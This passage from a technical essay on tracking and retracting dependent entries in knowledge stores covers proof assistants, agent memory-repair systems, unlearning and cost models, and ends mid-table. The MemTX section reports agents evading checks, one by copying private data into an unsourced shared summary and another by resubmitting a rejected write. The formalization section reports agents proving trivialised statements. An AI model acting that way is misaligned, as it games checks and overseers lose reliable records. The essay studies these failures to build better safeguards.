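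A store can represent part of this with de Kleer's extra premises. A premise such as "this model judges alloy substitutions soundly" can appear in every justification that depends on that judgement. If the model turns out to be bad at such judgements, the firm retracts that one premise and the system withdraws every substitution that has no other support. The method fails when a conclusion came from something the model learned in training that nobody stated as a premise.

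## What does it take to retract a concept rather than a fact?

Definitions are probably the most common unstated premises. Every entry about a melting point depends on what its writer meant by the term, and none of the nine entries in the alloy store defines it. Researchers designed truth maintenance systems for statements, which are true or false. A store of concepts also holds definitions, categories, rules of thumb and methods, which people use without asserting anything.

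A concept can go wrong in at least three ways. Someone may attach a false claim to it, such as a misprint about alloy K in table S. Its definition may not capture what people meant. Or the category itself may mislead by what it groups together or leaves out. The first fault is the familiar one, because someone can retract the claim and a program can follow the links to whatever rested on it. The other two affect those links differently.

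### A definition that misses the point

Suppose a tenth entry defines an alloy's melting point as the temperature at which the alloy is completely liquid. Most alloys melt gradually. Alloy K, say, starts to melt at 560 °C and is completely liquid at 640 °C. Both tables are then correct, and so is the subtraction in D. But the furnace operator needs to know when a part starts to melt, so the firm changes the definition to mean that temperature. The wording of the nine entries stays the same, but their status changes:

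| Entry | Under the new definition |
|---|---|
| A, B | False, because the tables give the temperature at which alloy K is completely liquid |
| C | False, because alloy K starts to melt at 560 °C |
| H | Unknown until somebody finds out when alloy L starts to melt |
| M | Depends on which temperature its writer measured the margin from |
| D | 500 °C or 420 °C, depending on M |
| E | Right if D is 500 °C, wrong if D is 420 °C |
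| G | Unsupported until somebody compares the new figures |
| F | Unaffected |

Eight of the nine entries need rechecking, although no table changed and nobody made a false claim. Searching for "melt" finds A, B, C, H and M, and links lead from those to D, E and G.

Retracting the definition like an ordinary premise would withdraw all eight entries, which is too much. A becomes true again if somebody rewords it as "completely liquid at 640 °C". M is harder to fix. If its writer measured the 140 degrees from the point where the alloy is completely liquid, program 3 is safe, but if the writer measured from the start of melting, the program runs 60 degrees too hot. Only a record of which definition the writer used would settle this.

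The claim that a definition captures what the operators need to know can be false, even though the definition itself is a choice and cannot be false in the way that A can. The store can record that claim as a premise supporting D and E, so that a melted part can be evidence against it.

### Entries that nobody wrote

Now suppose that the store correctly puts alloys K and L in the same family, sorted by melting point. A reader who needs a substitute for L searches the family, finds K and writes G. Alloy P, in another family, resists corrosion as L does and would have been a better substitute, but nobody compared P with L. If the firm later sorts its alloys by corrosion resistance, links will lead to the entries that cite the old families, but no link will show that this comparison is missing.

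In one real case, in 1977, the US Food and Drug Administration advised leaving women of childbearing potential out of most early drug trials. The category included single women and women using contraception. The agency reversed the advice in 1993, but this could not supply the results that the earlier trials would have produced if they had included these women.

A store could recover some of these missing entries by logging searches. When the firm drops a category, a program could list every search that people limited to that category and run them again. The log would be long, because people read far more than they write, and it would not contain the questions nobody asked because of the category. To find those, the firm could ask readers who have never seen the old categories what they would want to know.

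### How proof assistants report what a theorem rests on

Proof libraries have the best-developed links between definitions and what depends on them. A proof assistant is a program in which people, and increasingly language models, write definitions and proofs in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a core program called the kernel checks every inference. Lean's main library, Mathlib, had 1.9 million lines by 2025 (Baanen, Ballard et al., *Growing Mathlib*, 2025).

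Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished. Kyle Miller explains in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, that this word invokes an axiom that lets you prove anything. Other theorems that use the unproved one will then compile. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor shows two blue ticks beside a theorem even when something it depends on is unfinished. Relying on the ticks therefore has the same weakness as checking D only against C and M.

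Lean's #print axioms command lists every axiom used by a theorem or by anything the theorem depends on. A finished theorem should show at most the three standard axioms of Lean's logic. An unfinished lemma adds the "sorry" axiom to the list of every theorem that depends on it, however many steps away, and proving the lemma removes the axiom from those lists.

Lean can also accept the results of compiled code that the kernel does not check. Up to version 4.28, all theorems that relied on such code listed the same axiom, so a user could see that a theorem depended on the compiler but not which calculation it used. Since version 4.29, Lean has introduced a separate axiom for each calculation, which works like de Kleer's extra premise for each inference. If one calculation turns out to be wrong, only the theorems that list its axiom are in doubt.

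HOL, another family of proof assistants, can accept a theorem without proof from an outside tool, called an oracle. According to the manual page *mk_oracle_thm*, HOL tags the theorem with the tool's name and passes the tag on to every theorem derived from it. A theorem without a tag rests entirely on proof steps in HOL's own logic. HOL updates its records with each inference, as an assumption-based system does, while Lean compiles its list when a user asks. Each theorem normally has one stored proof, so a single list of axioms is enough.

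### Faultless proofs about the wrong thing

These reports don't reveal a wrong definition, because a definition is not an axiom. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives a toy example in which a library defines IsPrime to mean "prime and greater than 3". It is then possible to prove correctly that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who relies on the name will wrongly believe that this is also true of 2 and 3. In another thread of the Zulip Chat Archive, a user defines the Goldbach conjecture, an open problem about prime numbers, as the statement 1 + 1 = 2 and proves it in one line.

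Lean records which definitions each theorem uses, so a program can easily find the theorems that depend on a faulty one. Noticing the fault is harder, and how hard depends more on the theorem's statement than on the length of its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only positive integers, addition, equality and powers, so a reader can check its formal statement quickly. The theorem that Guu formalised connects the Monster, an enormous symmetry group, with a function from number theory. Its formal statement takes three lines, but the names in those lines refer to definitions spread across two large libraries. Guu uses the term "semantic debt" for what builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has checked.

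Such faults are common. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements, have fixed 291 that did not match the intended mathematics. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in five test sets and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could certify the fault, for example with a counterexample. Some problems appear in several variants, so these figures are not error rates. *h1* (2026) describes a formal version of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns shapes equivalent to a sphere. The formal version lacked a standard condition on how points are separated, so it also covered unusual spaces for which it is false.

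People seldom notice errors in a definition until they try to use it. In July 2024, Hwa reported an error in Mathlib's formula for the inverse of a surreal number, a kind of number that can be infinitely large or small (*Surreal inverse formula in mathlib4 is incorrect*, 2024). The formula discarded part of the number too early, so it used 0 where it should have used 1/2. Hwa noticed this while trying to prove that the result was an inverse, which nobody had yet done. He proposed a quick correction, but another user preferred to wait and add it with the proof, because attempting the proof might uncover more mistakes.

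*FormaTheoria* (2026), a project on the classification of finite simple groups, found an apparent misprint in a published definition when its program got stuck on a proposition that relied on that definition. A second published source had the same misprint, which suggests a common origin.

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of wrong definitions and their repair. Over 63 days, language-model agents wrote 126,367 lines of Lean to prove a theorem about quantum computation. One lemma was meant to turn a measurement into a tidier one close to it. The agents' first version required only that some tidy measurement exist, and they proved it with a trivial one in an unrelated space. Another claim equated a sum with a matrix expression, but the agents defined the sum as that expression, so the claim held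 automatically. Lean accepted both proofs. The first fault became apparent when later steps needed the closeness that the lemma did not provide, and a reviewer found the second.

The project tracked dependents with a blueprint, a graph that links each claim in the original paper to its Lean version and marks whether it is complete. On 29 April, only the main theorem still contained an explicit "sorry", but 114 of the blueprint's 283 items were incomplete. When the agents restored the intended statements in May, the number of "sorry" placeholders rose from one to ten, which was a sign of progress. Items that depended on the repaired statements lost their completion marks, which resembles labelling entries OUT. The agents proved the last of the ten on 23 May. One of the original paper's authors then checked the main statement, and the team reviewed every definition beneath it. The team later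 wrote a script to export the statement and those definitions into a single file, so that outsiders would not have to search 337 files.

Language models may need particular care here. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026), a review of a textbook that a model had formalised, found that the proofs were sound but that the model consistently tended to choose weak definitions.

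One remedy is to attach tests to definitions. About 36% of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* test or develop definitions, and most of these are small facts that should hold if a definition is right. The project also runs automatic provers on its open problems, and the resulting proofs and disproofs mainly reveal badly stated problems. A concept store could attach similar tests in ordinary language. The entry for "melting point" might include the test "A part held just below its melting point stays solid". Alloy K fails this test at 600 °C under the old definition. A failed test is a contradiction, so the search for culprits can reach the definition if the store has recorded the definition as a premise.

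### Binding entries to a version

When someone corrects a definition, the store can either apply the new version to every entry that uses the term or leave old entries bound to the old version.

Mathlib applies a revised definition everywhere. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) explains that users can revise even the most basic concepts, provided they fix everything that breaks. Lean shows them what breaks. If a maintainer removes "greater than 3" from IsPrime, the theorem about remainders stops compiling, because 2 and 3 are counterexamples. Adding "greater than 3" to a correct definition of primes can go unnoticed, because the theorem that every prime is greater than 1 still compiles, although it now covers fewer numbers. Compiling catches entries that a new definition has made false but misses those it has only weakened.

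Automatic checks can also find entries that people wrote too narrowly. When somebody proves a Mathlib theorem without one of its old conditions, a program flags later theorems that no longer need the condition. Such checks recover part of what is lost when a category is too narrow, but they only work on entries that already exist.

In the programming language Unison, existing code keeps using the old version of a definition after its name is reused for something else. Unison's *The big idea* explains that code refers to each definition by a hash, a value calculated from its content, and that names are stored separately. Chiusano (2020), in *How Unison reduces ecosystem churn*, distinguishes reusing a name from replacing a faulty definition, because people should not have to change anything when the old definition was correct.

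The same distinction would help the alloy store. Suppose version 1 of "melting point" means completely liquid and version 2 means starting to melt. An entry bound to version 1 remains true after the change, since A still correctly describes table S. If M turns out to be bound to version 2, a program can block its combination with C, which is bound to version 1. That check would have caught the mistake in D without any information about metals.

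Binding has a drawback when the old version is faulty. SoftwareMill's *trying out unison part 2 organising code* gives the hypothetical example of a security hole in a logging library. Adding the corrected library to an application does not close the hole if another library the application uses still refers to the old version. Guu describes a similar trade-off for proof libraries. Projects that upgrade must check that their statements still mean what they did, while those that stay on an old release miss the corrections in newer ones.

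When the firm replaces a faulty definition, a program should list the entries bound to the old version, along with their dependents, for somebody to re-examine. The order of re-examination matters. *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit* (2026) traces an indexing error in a published proof and finds that fixing the index is not enough, because several later calculations also have to be rerun in sequence. In the alloy store, the reviewer should start with M, because if its writer measured from the point where the alloy is completely liquid, D stays at 500 °C and nobody needs to reread E.

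A proof that two definitions agree can save readers some of this work. A pure metal melts at a single temperature, so both versions of "melting point" give the same figure for it. A program can therefore move entries about pure metals to version 2 without anyone rereading them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that formal mathematics requires such a proof even when mathematicians treat two definitions as interchangeable.

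In ordinary language, words are bound to definitions only approximately. A program can record which definition was current when somebody wrote an entry, but the writer may never have read it and may have used the word in a different sense.

### What justifies a rule of thumb?

Suppose an experienced operator writes, "If a part warps, run it again with the peak 20 °C lower before trying anything else." This is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, and it does not follow from other entries. But it depends on the claim that parts of this kind usually come out without warping after this change, and more often than after the alternatives. That claim can be IN or OUT, and a record of trials can support it.

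The record needs to include failures, the conditions of each trial, and a comparison. If 27 of 30 warped parts come out straight after a run at the lower peak, but 27 of 30 also come out straight after a second run at the original peak, the trials give no reason to prefer the rule. The conditions matter because trials with alloy K support using the rule on alloy L only if the two alloys behave alike, and the store should record that assumption as a separate premise.

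Ordinary justifications handle evidence from repeated trials poorly. Suppose the firm accepts M, the margin of 140 °C, after 29 loads in a row come out intact, because a run that long would happen less than 5% of the time if one load in ten melted. The firm has 40 such trials. If one justification lists all 40, discrediting any one of them takes M OUT, even though 39 remain. If each trial is its own justification, M stays IN even if only one is left, which is very weak evidence. Giving every set of 29 trials its own justification would be exact but would take about 2.3 billion justifications.

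A program can count the trials instead. If the firm finds that a faulty thermometer spoiled five of them, 35 remain and M stays IN. If it spoiled 15, only 25 remain, and M goes OUT until four more loads come out intact. A load that melts counts against M, so the firm would need a stricter test that allows for failures.

Know-how raises a further problem because experts often cannot state all of it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". The operator who wrote the rule about warped parts may have had thirty years of good results partly by judging from the colour of the metal which parts were worth running again. Because the operator's skill may explain those results, evidence for the written rule has to come from trials by people who had nothing else to go on.

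The store should also link each trial to the wording of the rule that people followed. If somebody changes 20 °C to 30 °C, the new rule starts with no trials unless somebody can justify carrying the old ones over.

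## What should happen to withdrawn entries?

Suppose the firm loses both tables. The store withdraws C, D and E, so the furnace operator has no approved program for alloy K but still has loads to treat. Someone has to find a new melting point, recalculate the limit and compare it with program 3. Producing a correct replacement for a withdrawn entry is called repair, and truth maintenance systems leave it to the reasoner. In the 1980s, the reasoner could apply its rules again and get the right answer. A language model may make a mistake when it redoes an inference, so a store can detect a change and still end up with a wrong replacement.

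### Detection without repair

Xu and colleagues built MemShift to measure the two failures separately. Its test data cover twelve months in the lives of invented people, with about 2.2 million tokens of e-mails, calendars, contacts and other records per person. An assistant's memory holds 48 items derived from each person's records. Forty-two are facts stated in the records, such as a contact's employer. The other six depend on the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" might mean everyone with whom the person had at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

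MemShift then makes one of five kinds of change:

- Source revision: new events alter the records, as when a meeting moves.
- Deletion: a record disappears.
- Redefinition: the person changes what "important" means, while every record stays the same.
- Writer switch: a different model takes over the memory.
- Export: the memory moves to another product.

The last three add no text to the records, so tests that announce every change in a new message cannot cover them.

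For the items whose correct value has changed, the share that the memory gets right is

Update = (1 − m)r + ma.

Here m is the share of changed items that the memory failed to invalidate, and r is the share of re-derived items that are correct. The share of missed items that are correct anyway is a, for instance because the memory derived a new value when later records arrived. A memory that misses 20% of the changes, repairs 90% of the rest correctly and is right about 10% of those it missed scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

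A memory that detects no changes (m = 1) scores a, and one that detects every change (m = 0) scores r, so detection changes the score by r − a, which can be negative. With the open model Qwen3.5-9B as the writer, a memory that detected no redefinitions gave the right value for 7.5% of the changed definition-based items. A memory that detected nearly all of them and had the model derive the values again scored 6.7%. When a program recomputed the values exactly, r rose to 100% and a to 61.8%, so detection added 38 percentage points.

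### Programs and stronger models

Xu and colleagues tested four open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. After any kind of change to the records or definitions, no model correctly re-derived more than 25% of the changed definition-based values, while exact recomputation got at least 91% right. The models did much better on plain facts. After a source revision, Qwen3.5-9B correctly re-derived 89.1% of them, close to the 90.7% for exact recomputation.

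Definition-based values are harder because the writer must examine many records and apply a rule to each. An alloy store would contain similar entries, such as a list of every alloy that is safe in program 3.

A model can write a program for the definition instead of working out the value itself. Xu and colleagues gave the model the one-sentence definition and the names of the data fields, and a restricted interpreter ran the resulting program on the records. The table shows Update after a redefinition, over all changed items, with Qwen3.5-9B as the writer:

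| How the memory computes a new value | Changes not detected | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| The model derives it | 26.9% | 27.1% |
| A program written by the model | 45.0% | 70.4% |
| Exact recomputation | 64.7% | 91.6% |

Most of the programs' harmful errors were wrong values, not crashes. Returning error messages to the model made more programs run but repaired no more items. The programs also did worse than the model on plain facts after a deletion, mainly because they returned values from records that no longer existed. A store that uses such programs should check that each record they name still exists.

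Stronger models needed less help updating values after a source revision. When the text retrieved for the writer contained every relevant record, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly re-derived 94.4% and 91.7% of the changed definition-based values, as many as exact recomputation did, while Qwen3.5-9B re-derived 36.8%. But retrieval often left records out. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.0% from the retrieved selection and 91.8% when it received every live record, which took up to 44,357 tokens for one value. A model with a short context cannot read that much text, but it can write a program that goes through the records.

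These definitions are one-sentence rules over structured fields. G depends on a judgement, "close enough to swap", that has no such rule, so a program could not repair G until somebody wrote one.

### Records that join later

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of detecting changes. One invalidates an item whenever anything arrives in the sources it draws on, such as the calendar. Every source receives something between checks, so this method re-derived more than 99% of the unchanged items. The other monitors only the records that the writer cited, similar to how a justification works.

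Watching citations caught every redefinition, because the memory also stored the version of the definition. But after a source revision it missed 16.9% of the items whose correct value had changed, and after a redefinition it missed 32.4%. Most of the missed changes came from records that entered an item's scope after the writer had finished, or that dropped out of a time window. For example, a contact can reach the required number of meetings next month without any change to what the writer cited.

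Justifications have the same weakness. Suppose a reader lists the alloys that are safe in program 3 and cites the entries for K and L. If somebody then adds alloy P, with a limit of 520 °C, the list stays IN although it is incomplete, because nothing links P to it. The reader can prevent this by putting "another alloy qualifies" in the out-list of the justification. In practice, the store would have to rerun the reader's logged search whenever someone adds an alloy. Entries that depend on the date also need an expiry time, because no new record arrives when a period runs out.

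Exporting a memory can lose the links altogether. When Xu and colleagues exported the version records along with the items, the receiving product detected later changes just as well as the original had, but without those records it detected none.

### Withdraw first, then rebuild

A store with many withdrawn entries has to decide the order of repairs and which ones to attempt. MEMOREPAIR, the system by Zhao and colleagues, does this in five steps:

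1. Take the failed entry and everything derived from it out of service.
2. Choose a method for replacing each derived entry. A program can rerun a fixed calculation, and a model can rewrite a summary or procedure from sources that are still valid. A skill stored in model weights needs further training. If none of these is possible, the entry stays out.
3. Select which replacements are worth building.
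4. Build them in order, so that each entry comes after the ones it uses.
5. Test each replacement and publish it only if it passes and its own repaired predecessors have also passed. If one fails, it and everything that needs it stay out of service.

Rebuilding first and withdrawing later would be faster. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, skipping the initial withdrawal cut the repair time to 52% of its usual length, but all the old entries remained available during the repair.

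Suppose the firm can rebuild C by melting a sample, D by subtracting the margin and E by comparing the result with program 3. It gives each entry a value for having it back and a cost for rebuilding it. A parameter λ sets how heavily cost counts against value, and the firm starts with λ = 1:

| Entry | Value | Cost | Value minus cost | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 4 | −3 | nothing else withdrawn |
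| D | 2 | 1 | +1 | C |
| E | 6 | 2 | +4 | D |

The rule selects the set of entries with the highest total of value minus λ times cost. A set can include an entry only if it also includes every withdrawn entry that the replacement needs. The firm can rebuild nothing (a total of 0), C alone (−3), C and D (−2), or all three (+2). It should rebuild all three, even though C alone is not worth rebuilding. If E's value were 3, the total for all three would be −1, so the firm would rebuild nothing.

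With hundreds of withdrawn entries, a program cannot try every set. Zhao and colleagues treat the problem as cutting a network, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly. A pipe runs from a source to each entry with a positive net value, and from each entry with a negative net value to a drain. Each pipe's capacity is the size of that net value. Pipes that cannot be cut run from each entry to the entries it needs. In the example, the source feeds D with capacity 1 and E with capacity 4, and C drains with capacity 3. Cutting C's pipe stops the flow by removing a capacity of 3, while cutting D's and E's would remove 5, so the algorithm cuts C's. The entries still connected to the source are the ones to rebuild, and their total net value is 5 − 3 = 2. If E's value were 3, cutting the two source pipes would remove a capacity of only 2, and no entries would stay connected to the source.

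The answer depends on λ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.3 in their main tests. At that weight, the firm would rebuild all three entries even with E's value at 3, for a total of 3.9. A fixed budget would make the problem harder, because the firm would have to find the best set of entries that fits within it.

On ToolBench, a collection of tool-use records, MEMOREPAIR restored 22.4% of the entries it could attempt after a deletion, 45.1% after a correction and 36.5% after a change to a tool's interface. Attempting every possible repair restored 24.6%, 48.8% and 38.7%. MEMOREPAIR therefore restored over 90% as many entries for 57% to 66% of the repair cost. Even exhaustive repair left most entries out of service, and it restored only 5.5% after deletions on a second benchmark, MemoryArena. Because repair restores so few entries, a store should avoid withdrawing those that still have good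 support.

No withdrawn entry remained available unless it had passed the tests, which the design guarantees when the links are complete. Dropping 1% of the links at random left 17.7% of the affected entries available, and dropping 5% left 61.8%. Independent losses would produce these figures if each entry depended on a chain of about 19 links.

A replacement entry can pass the tests and still be wrong. Checking only the format let through 88.6% of the faulty replacements, and checking only task performance let through 29.8%. The combined checks stopped all of them in this experiment, but a real store will contain errors that its tests do not cover.

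### Different treatment for different entries

Some withdrawn entries can still be useful. MemTX, a system by Li and colleagues, treats each type of record differently when it retracts something. It permanently revokes beliefs derived from the retracted record, but quarantines summaries, profiles and search indexes so that a model can rebuild them from the surviving sources. A customer's profile may contain twenty correct facts besides the mistaken refund eligibility, and deleting it would lose them all. Removing this follow-up from MemTX lowered its task success by about eleven percentage points on 90 test cases.

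*PACMI* uses four states instead of two labels. An entry can be active, in need of verification, kept only as history, or superseded. When new evidence replaces an entry, that entry becomes superseded, entries it supports need verification, and decisions that used those entries become history. Suppose someone plans a trip around Hotel X and the hotel sells out. The claim that the hotel is available becomes superseded, the recommendation based on it needs verification, and the booking decision stays as a record of the earlier plan.

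The search ranks active entries slightly higher and superseded ones lower when a question is about the present, and ranks older records higher when it is about the past. On PACMI's own test set, removing this treatment of history lowered accuracy on historical questions from 100% to 36%. A simpler method, which had a model rewrite outdated entries in place, scored 42% on the same questions because it had overwritten the earlier facts.

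The evidence that marking dependent entries improves answers is weaker. Wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 when PACMI stopped following links, but the p-value was 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each test case had only six older memories, and the model could see five entries at a time. It saw the new evidence in 98.7% of cases, so it could often correct the answer without the marks. In a store with 100,000 entries, a reader will usually not see the new evidence, and links had a large benefit under those conditions in the Tether experiments.

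### Entries that should have stayed

MEMOREPAIR, MemTX and PACMI follow links from a failed entry without checking whether its dependents have other support. So if table S fails, all three affect C, D and E as well as G, even though table T still supports C.

MEMOREPAIR can rebuild C from table T, but the firm has to pay for the rebuild, and the selection rule may exclude it. MemTX permanently revokes C and blocks new entries that cite it, so somebody has to write C, D and E again. PACMI leaves the entries readable but marks them as doubtful. A truth maintenance system would have kept C, D and E IN by reading C's second justification from a file.

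StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, does check for other support, although it has to find the dependencies in ordinary text. For each possible link, a model judges whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise failed and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the conclusion would fail, and weak if the premise supports the conclusion but isn't necessary for it. If the conclusion would be unaffected, there is no link.

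When a premise fails, StateGraph looks for independent support that is still valid and not circular. If it finds none, it takes an entry with a strict link out of use and marks an entry with a weak link as uncertain.

The project tested this on 50 cases written for the purpose. The first column of the table combines two rates, the share of withdrawals that were correct and the share of necessary withdrawals that the system made:

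| Version of StateGraph | Accuracy of withdrawals (F1) | Over-withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5% | 5.2% |
| Without testing whether links are real | 65.9% | 19.0% |
| Without the check for other support | 68.2% | 21.0% |
| Every reachable entry withdrawn | 62.8% | 25.0% |
| Without following links | 45.6% | 7.0% |

Without the check for other support, over-withdrawal was four times as high. These results come from small numbers of artificial cases, all run with one model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash. The project's records no longer show how many times each version was run. The same model also proposed the links, tested them and looked for other support, so it could repeat one mistake at each stage.

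Weak links also cause a problem when support fails in stages. Suppose the writer of C had both tables open. C would survive the loss of either, so StateGraph would mark both links as weak. If the firm then lost both tables, StateGraph would mark C as uncertain but would not pass that uncertainty on to D and E, which would remain in use. Recording {A} and {B} as separate justifications for C avoids this.

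### Actions already taken

Withdrawing E does not restore the loads that program 3 has already melted. But if the store records each load as an entry that rests on E, a program can list every load that needs inspection when E goes OUT. The store can link each part made from alloy K because of G to G in the same way, so the firm knows which machines to check.

MemTX records actions in this way and also tries to stop them from happening too early. A new record starts as a draft that other agents cannot normally see. Before committing it to the shared store, MemTX checks four things:

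- The writer's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source is highly trusted.
- The record is valid at the current time.
- It does not conflict with an existing record that should take priority.
- Nothing it was derived from is waiting to be retracted.

MemTX blocks tools that can do something irreversible, such as paying a refund, until the relevant drafts are settled. If a retracted belief has already caused an action, MemTX records an obligation to compensate for the action if possible. Otherwise, it records the action as an irreversible effect that got through. Either way, a person or another program still has to deal with the consequences.

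Li and colleagues replayed 24 refund scenarios with five language models as the agent. MemTX allowed no refunds based on wrong values. With GPT-5.5, a rival method that had matched MemTX on the main test issued such refunds in a quarter of the scenarios. Li and colleagues also checked 5.5 million states of the protocol by computer and found no violation of its rules. This check verifies the protocol's bookkeeping, including that a retraction reaches every recorded dependent, but it does not test whether the recorded beliefs are true.

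MemTX failed when agents worked around the transactions it checks. In one set of tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from, then acted on the summary. Every method failed every one of these cases. In another set, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated write, and the agent submitted it again in a new transaction. By then the competing record was part of the starting point, so the write no longer counted as outdated. On three of the five models, no method stopped this. A store should therefore keep a record of rejected entries and compare new submissions with it.

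### Beliefs inside a model

Some agents also train models on what the store contains. A firm might train a small model on its furnace records, and after table S fails, that model may still output 500 °C without opening any entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this problem with a skill trained on ToolBench data. Further training alone suppressed 85.7% of the targeted knowledge, but 83.4% of later actions still used outdated information from the store. Withdrawing entries alone eliminated the use of outdated entries but suppressed only 12.5% of the targeted knowledge. Doing both eliminated the use of outdated entries and suppressed 86.4% of that knowledge. Retraining the skill from valid data suppressed 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computation as the further training.

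The store can find such skills only if it records which entries went into their training. A general language model has no such record for most of its beliefs. It may have learned alloy K's melting point from thousands of pages, and no part of its weights corresponds to a single entry that someone could delete.

Researchers call the removal of such influence machine unlearning. Because training involves chance, the strictest version requires unlearning to produce the same range of models, with the same probabilities, as retraining from scratch without the unwanted data. Matching answers to a list of test questions is not enough. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to August 2026, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish unlearning from deleting a stored record and from teaching a model to refuse, either of which can leave the influence in place. They conclude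 that tests on a model alone cannot show that information has also gone from the memories and databases around it, or that it will stay gone after later updates.

The usual tests can also miss what remains in the model. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model can appear to have forgotten something and still reveal it when someone rephrases the question or asks it to play a role.

Knowledge editing is meant to replace a fact rather than remove it, often by changing selected weights. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes two kinds of side effects. An edit may change other facts about the same thing, such as alloy K's density, or seemingly unrelated facts that the model represents in a similar way. A store's links cannot be used to find the second kind because they do not describe the model's internal representations.

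Changing the text that a model reads seems more reliable. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) compared methods on 100 edits from RippleEdits, which tests whether a model gets the consequences of a changed fact right and leaves unrelated facts alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, putting the correction in the context as text scored 0.44, while three editing methods scored between 0.14 and 0.17 and the unedited model scored 0.15. The gap was smaller for the older GPT-J-6B, where the best editor scored 0.34 and text in context scored 0.40. Singh worked alone and tested small, dated models, and newer methods may do better. But Singh's own method also scored lower than plain text, so the result does not favour its author.

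Repeated edits can add to the damage. In Singh's tests, two models edited with the ROME method had lost all their earlier edits by the 25th edit. In the same test, GPT-J-6B kept its earlier edits when edited with MEMIT, a method designed for large numbers of edits. A store that receives corrections every week should therefore keep them as entries and supply them to the model as text.

A score of 0.44 still leaves more than half of the test unsolved, so giving a model a correction does not ensure that it applies the consequences. After table S fails, the store should show the correction to anyone who writes about alloy K, and a second reader should check whether the new entry still uses the old figure.

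## How much error could this contain in a shared store, and at what cost?

Recording links uses tokens on every write, although most entries never lose their support. Whether the records are worth those tokens depends on how often somebody retracts a premise, how many entries rest on it, and what the firm would otherwise do about those entries.

### A cost model for the alloy store

This model uses invented prices. Suppose the alloy store has grown to 10,000 entries. A writer spends 100 extra tokens on listing an entry's justification, and a model spends 2,000 tokens on re-checking an entry against its supports. The firm then pays

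Total = Nr + R(d + w)c

Here N is the number of entries, r the tokens for recording each one, R the number of retractions, d the number of entries that lose their support per retraction, w the number of good entries withdrawn by mistake, and c the tokens for one re-check. Re-checking the whole store after every retraction would take RNc tokens. The formula leaves out storing and tracing the links, which need no model calls.

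Recording the links takes 1 million tokens in total. If a retraction removes the support of 200 entries, re-checking them takes 400,000 tokens, while re-checking everything takes 20 million, so the links save 19.6 million. If 6,000 entries lose their support, re-checking them takes 12 million, and the links save 8 million. In a single retraction, the links save at least as many tokens as recording them took, unless the retraction affects more than 9,500 of the 10,000 entries.

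Mistaken withdrawals can take more tokens to re-check than correct ones. If the store also withdrew 9.6% of its good entries, as Tether did in its main test, the firm would have to re-check 941 more entries. That would take 1.9 million tokens, over four times as many as the 200 real dependents need. Rebuilding matters less to the comparison because the firm has to replace the same false entries however it finds them.

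The figure of 19.6 million tokens is the most favourable one for links, because few firms would re-check everything. If a store dates its entries, a firm can re-check only those written or revised while table S was in the store, since no others can depend on it. If the store gains 100 entries a day and table S arrived 20 days ago, only 2,000 entries need re-checking, which takes 4 million tokens. Links reduce this to 400,000, saving 3.6 million. Recording the justifications of new entries takes about 300,000 tokens a month, so one such retraction a year saves roughly as many tokens as the recording uses. If table S was among the first entries, the dates don't narrow the search.

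If the firm would otherwise re-check nothing, links save no tokens. Recording the links and re-checking 200 entries takes 1.4 million tokens, or 7,000 per entry. This is worthwhile only if leaving a doubtful entry in use does more harm, on average, than using 7,000 tokens. Errors in a store of private notes might never do that much harm, but one melted load probably would.

The firm could also re-check entries only when somebody uses them. Suppose readers reopen 1,000 of the 10,000 entries after the retraction, chosen at random. Without links, a model has to re-check all 1,000, which takes 2 million tokens. With links, it re-checks only about 20, which takes 40,000. If readers reopened only 500 entries, links would save about 980,000 tokens per retraction, slightly less than the million used to record the links.

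All these comparisons understate the work needed when entries have no links. Each check covers only one step, so a model has to start with the entries nearest the premises and work upwards, but no program can determine that order without links.

A store of conclusions that people rarely reuse may also waste tokens, even if it contains no errors. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses a model to summarise long conversations, then answers questions from the summaries and a few retrieved passages. On a collection with about 200 questions per conversation, the method used 7.3% of the input tokens needed to reread the conversation for each question, counting those used to write the summaries, and scored slightly higher (0.552 against 0.535). On a collection with one question per conversation, it used slightly more input tokens than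 rereading and scored lower (0.598 against 0.668).

### Delay, missing links and heavy reuse

A retraction takes effect only from the day somebody makes it. If readers open a false entry 50 times a day and nobody discovers the error for 20 days, they will have opened it 1,000 times. A program can follow links to the entries those readers wrote, but not to decisions they never recorded. If the store logs who opened the entry, the firm can at least warn those readers.

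The number of dependents also grows during the delay. If each affected entry leads to one new entry every five days, the number of affected entries doubles in that time, so a false premise has 15 dependents after 20 days and 255 after 40.

Missing links let errors through even after the retraction, and more often on longer chains. The table assumes that links go missing independently, and it includes the two lower levels of link recall from the Tether tests, 0.84 and 0.66. The last column assumes that a false conclusion three links away would otherwise stay in use for 100 days, and that somebody retracts the premise after 20:

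| Link recall | Three-link chain intact | Ten-link chain intact | Reads of the false conclusion prevented |
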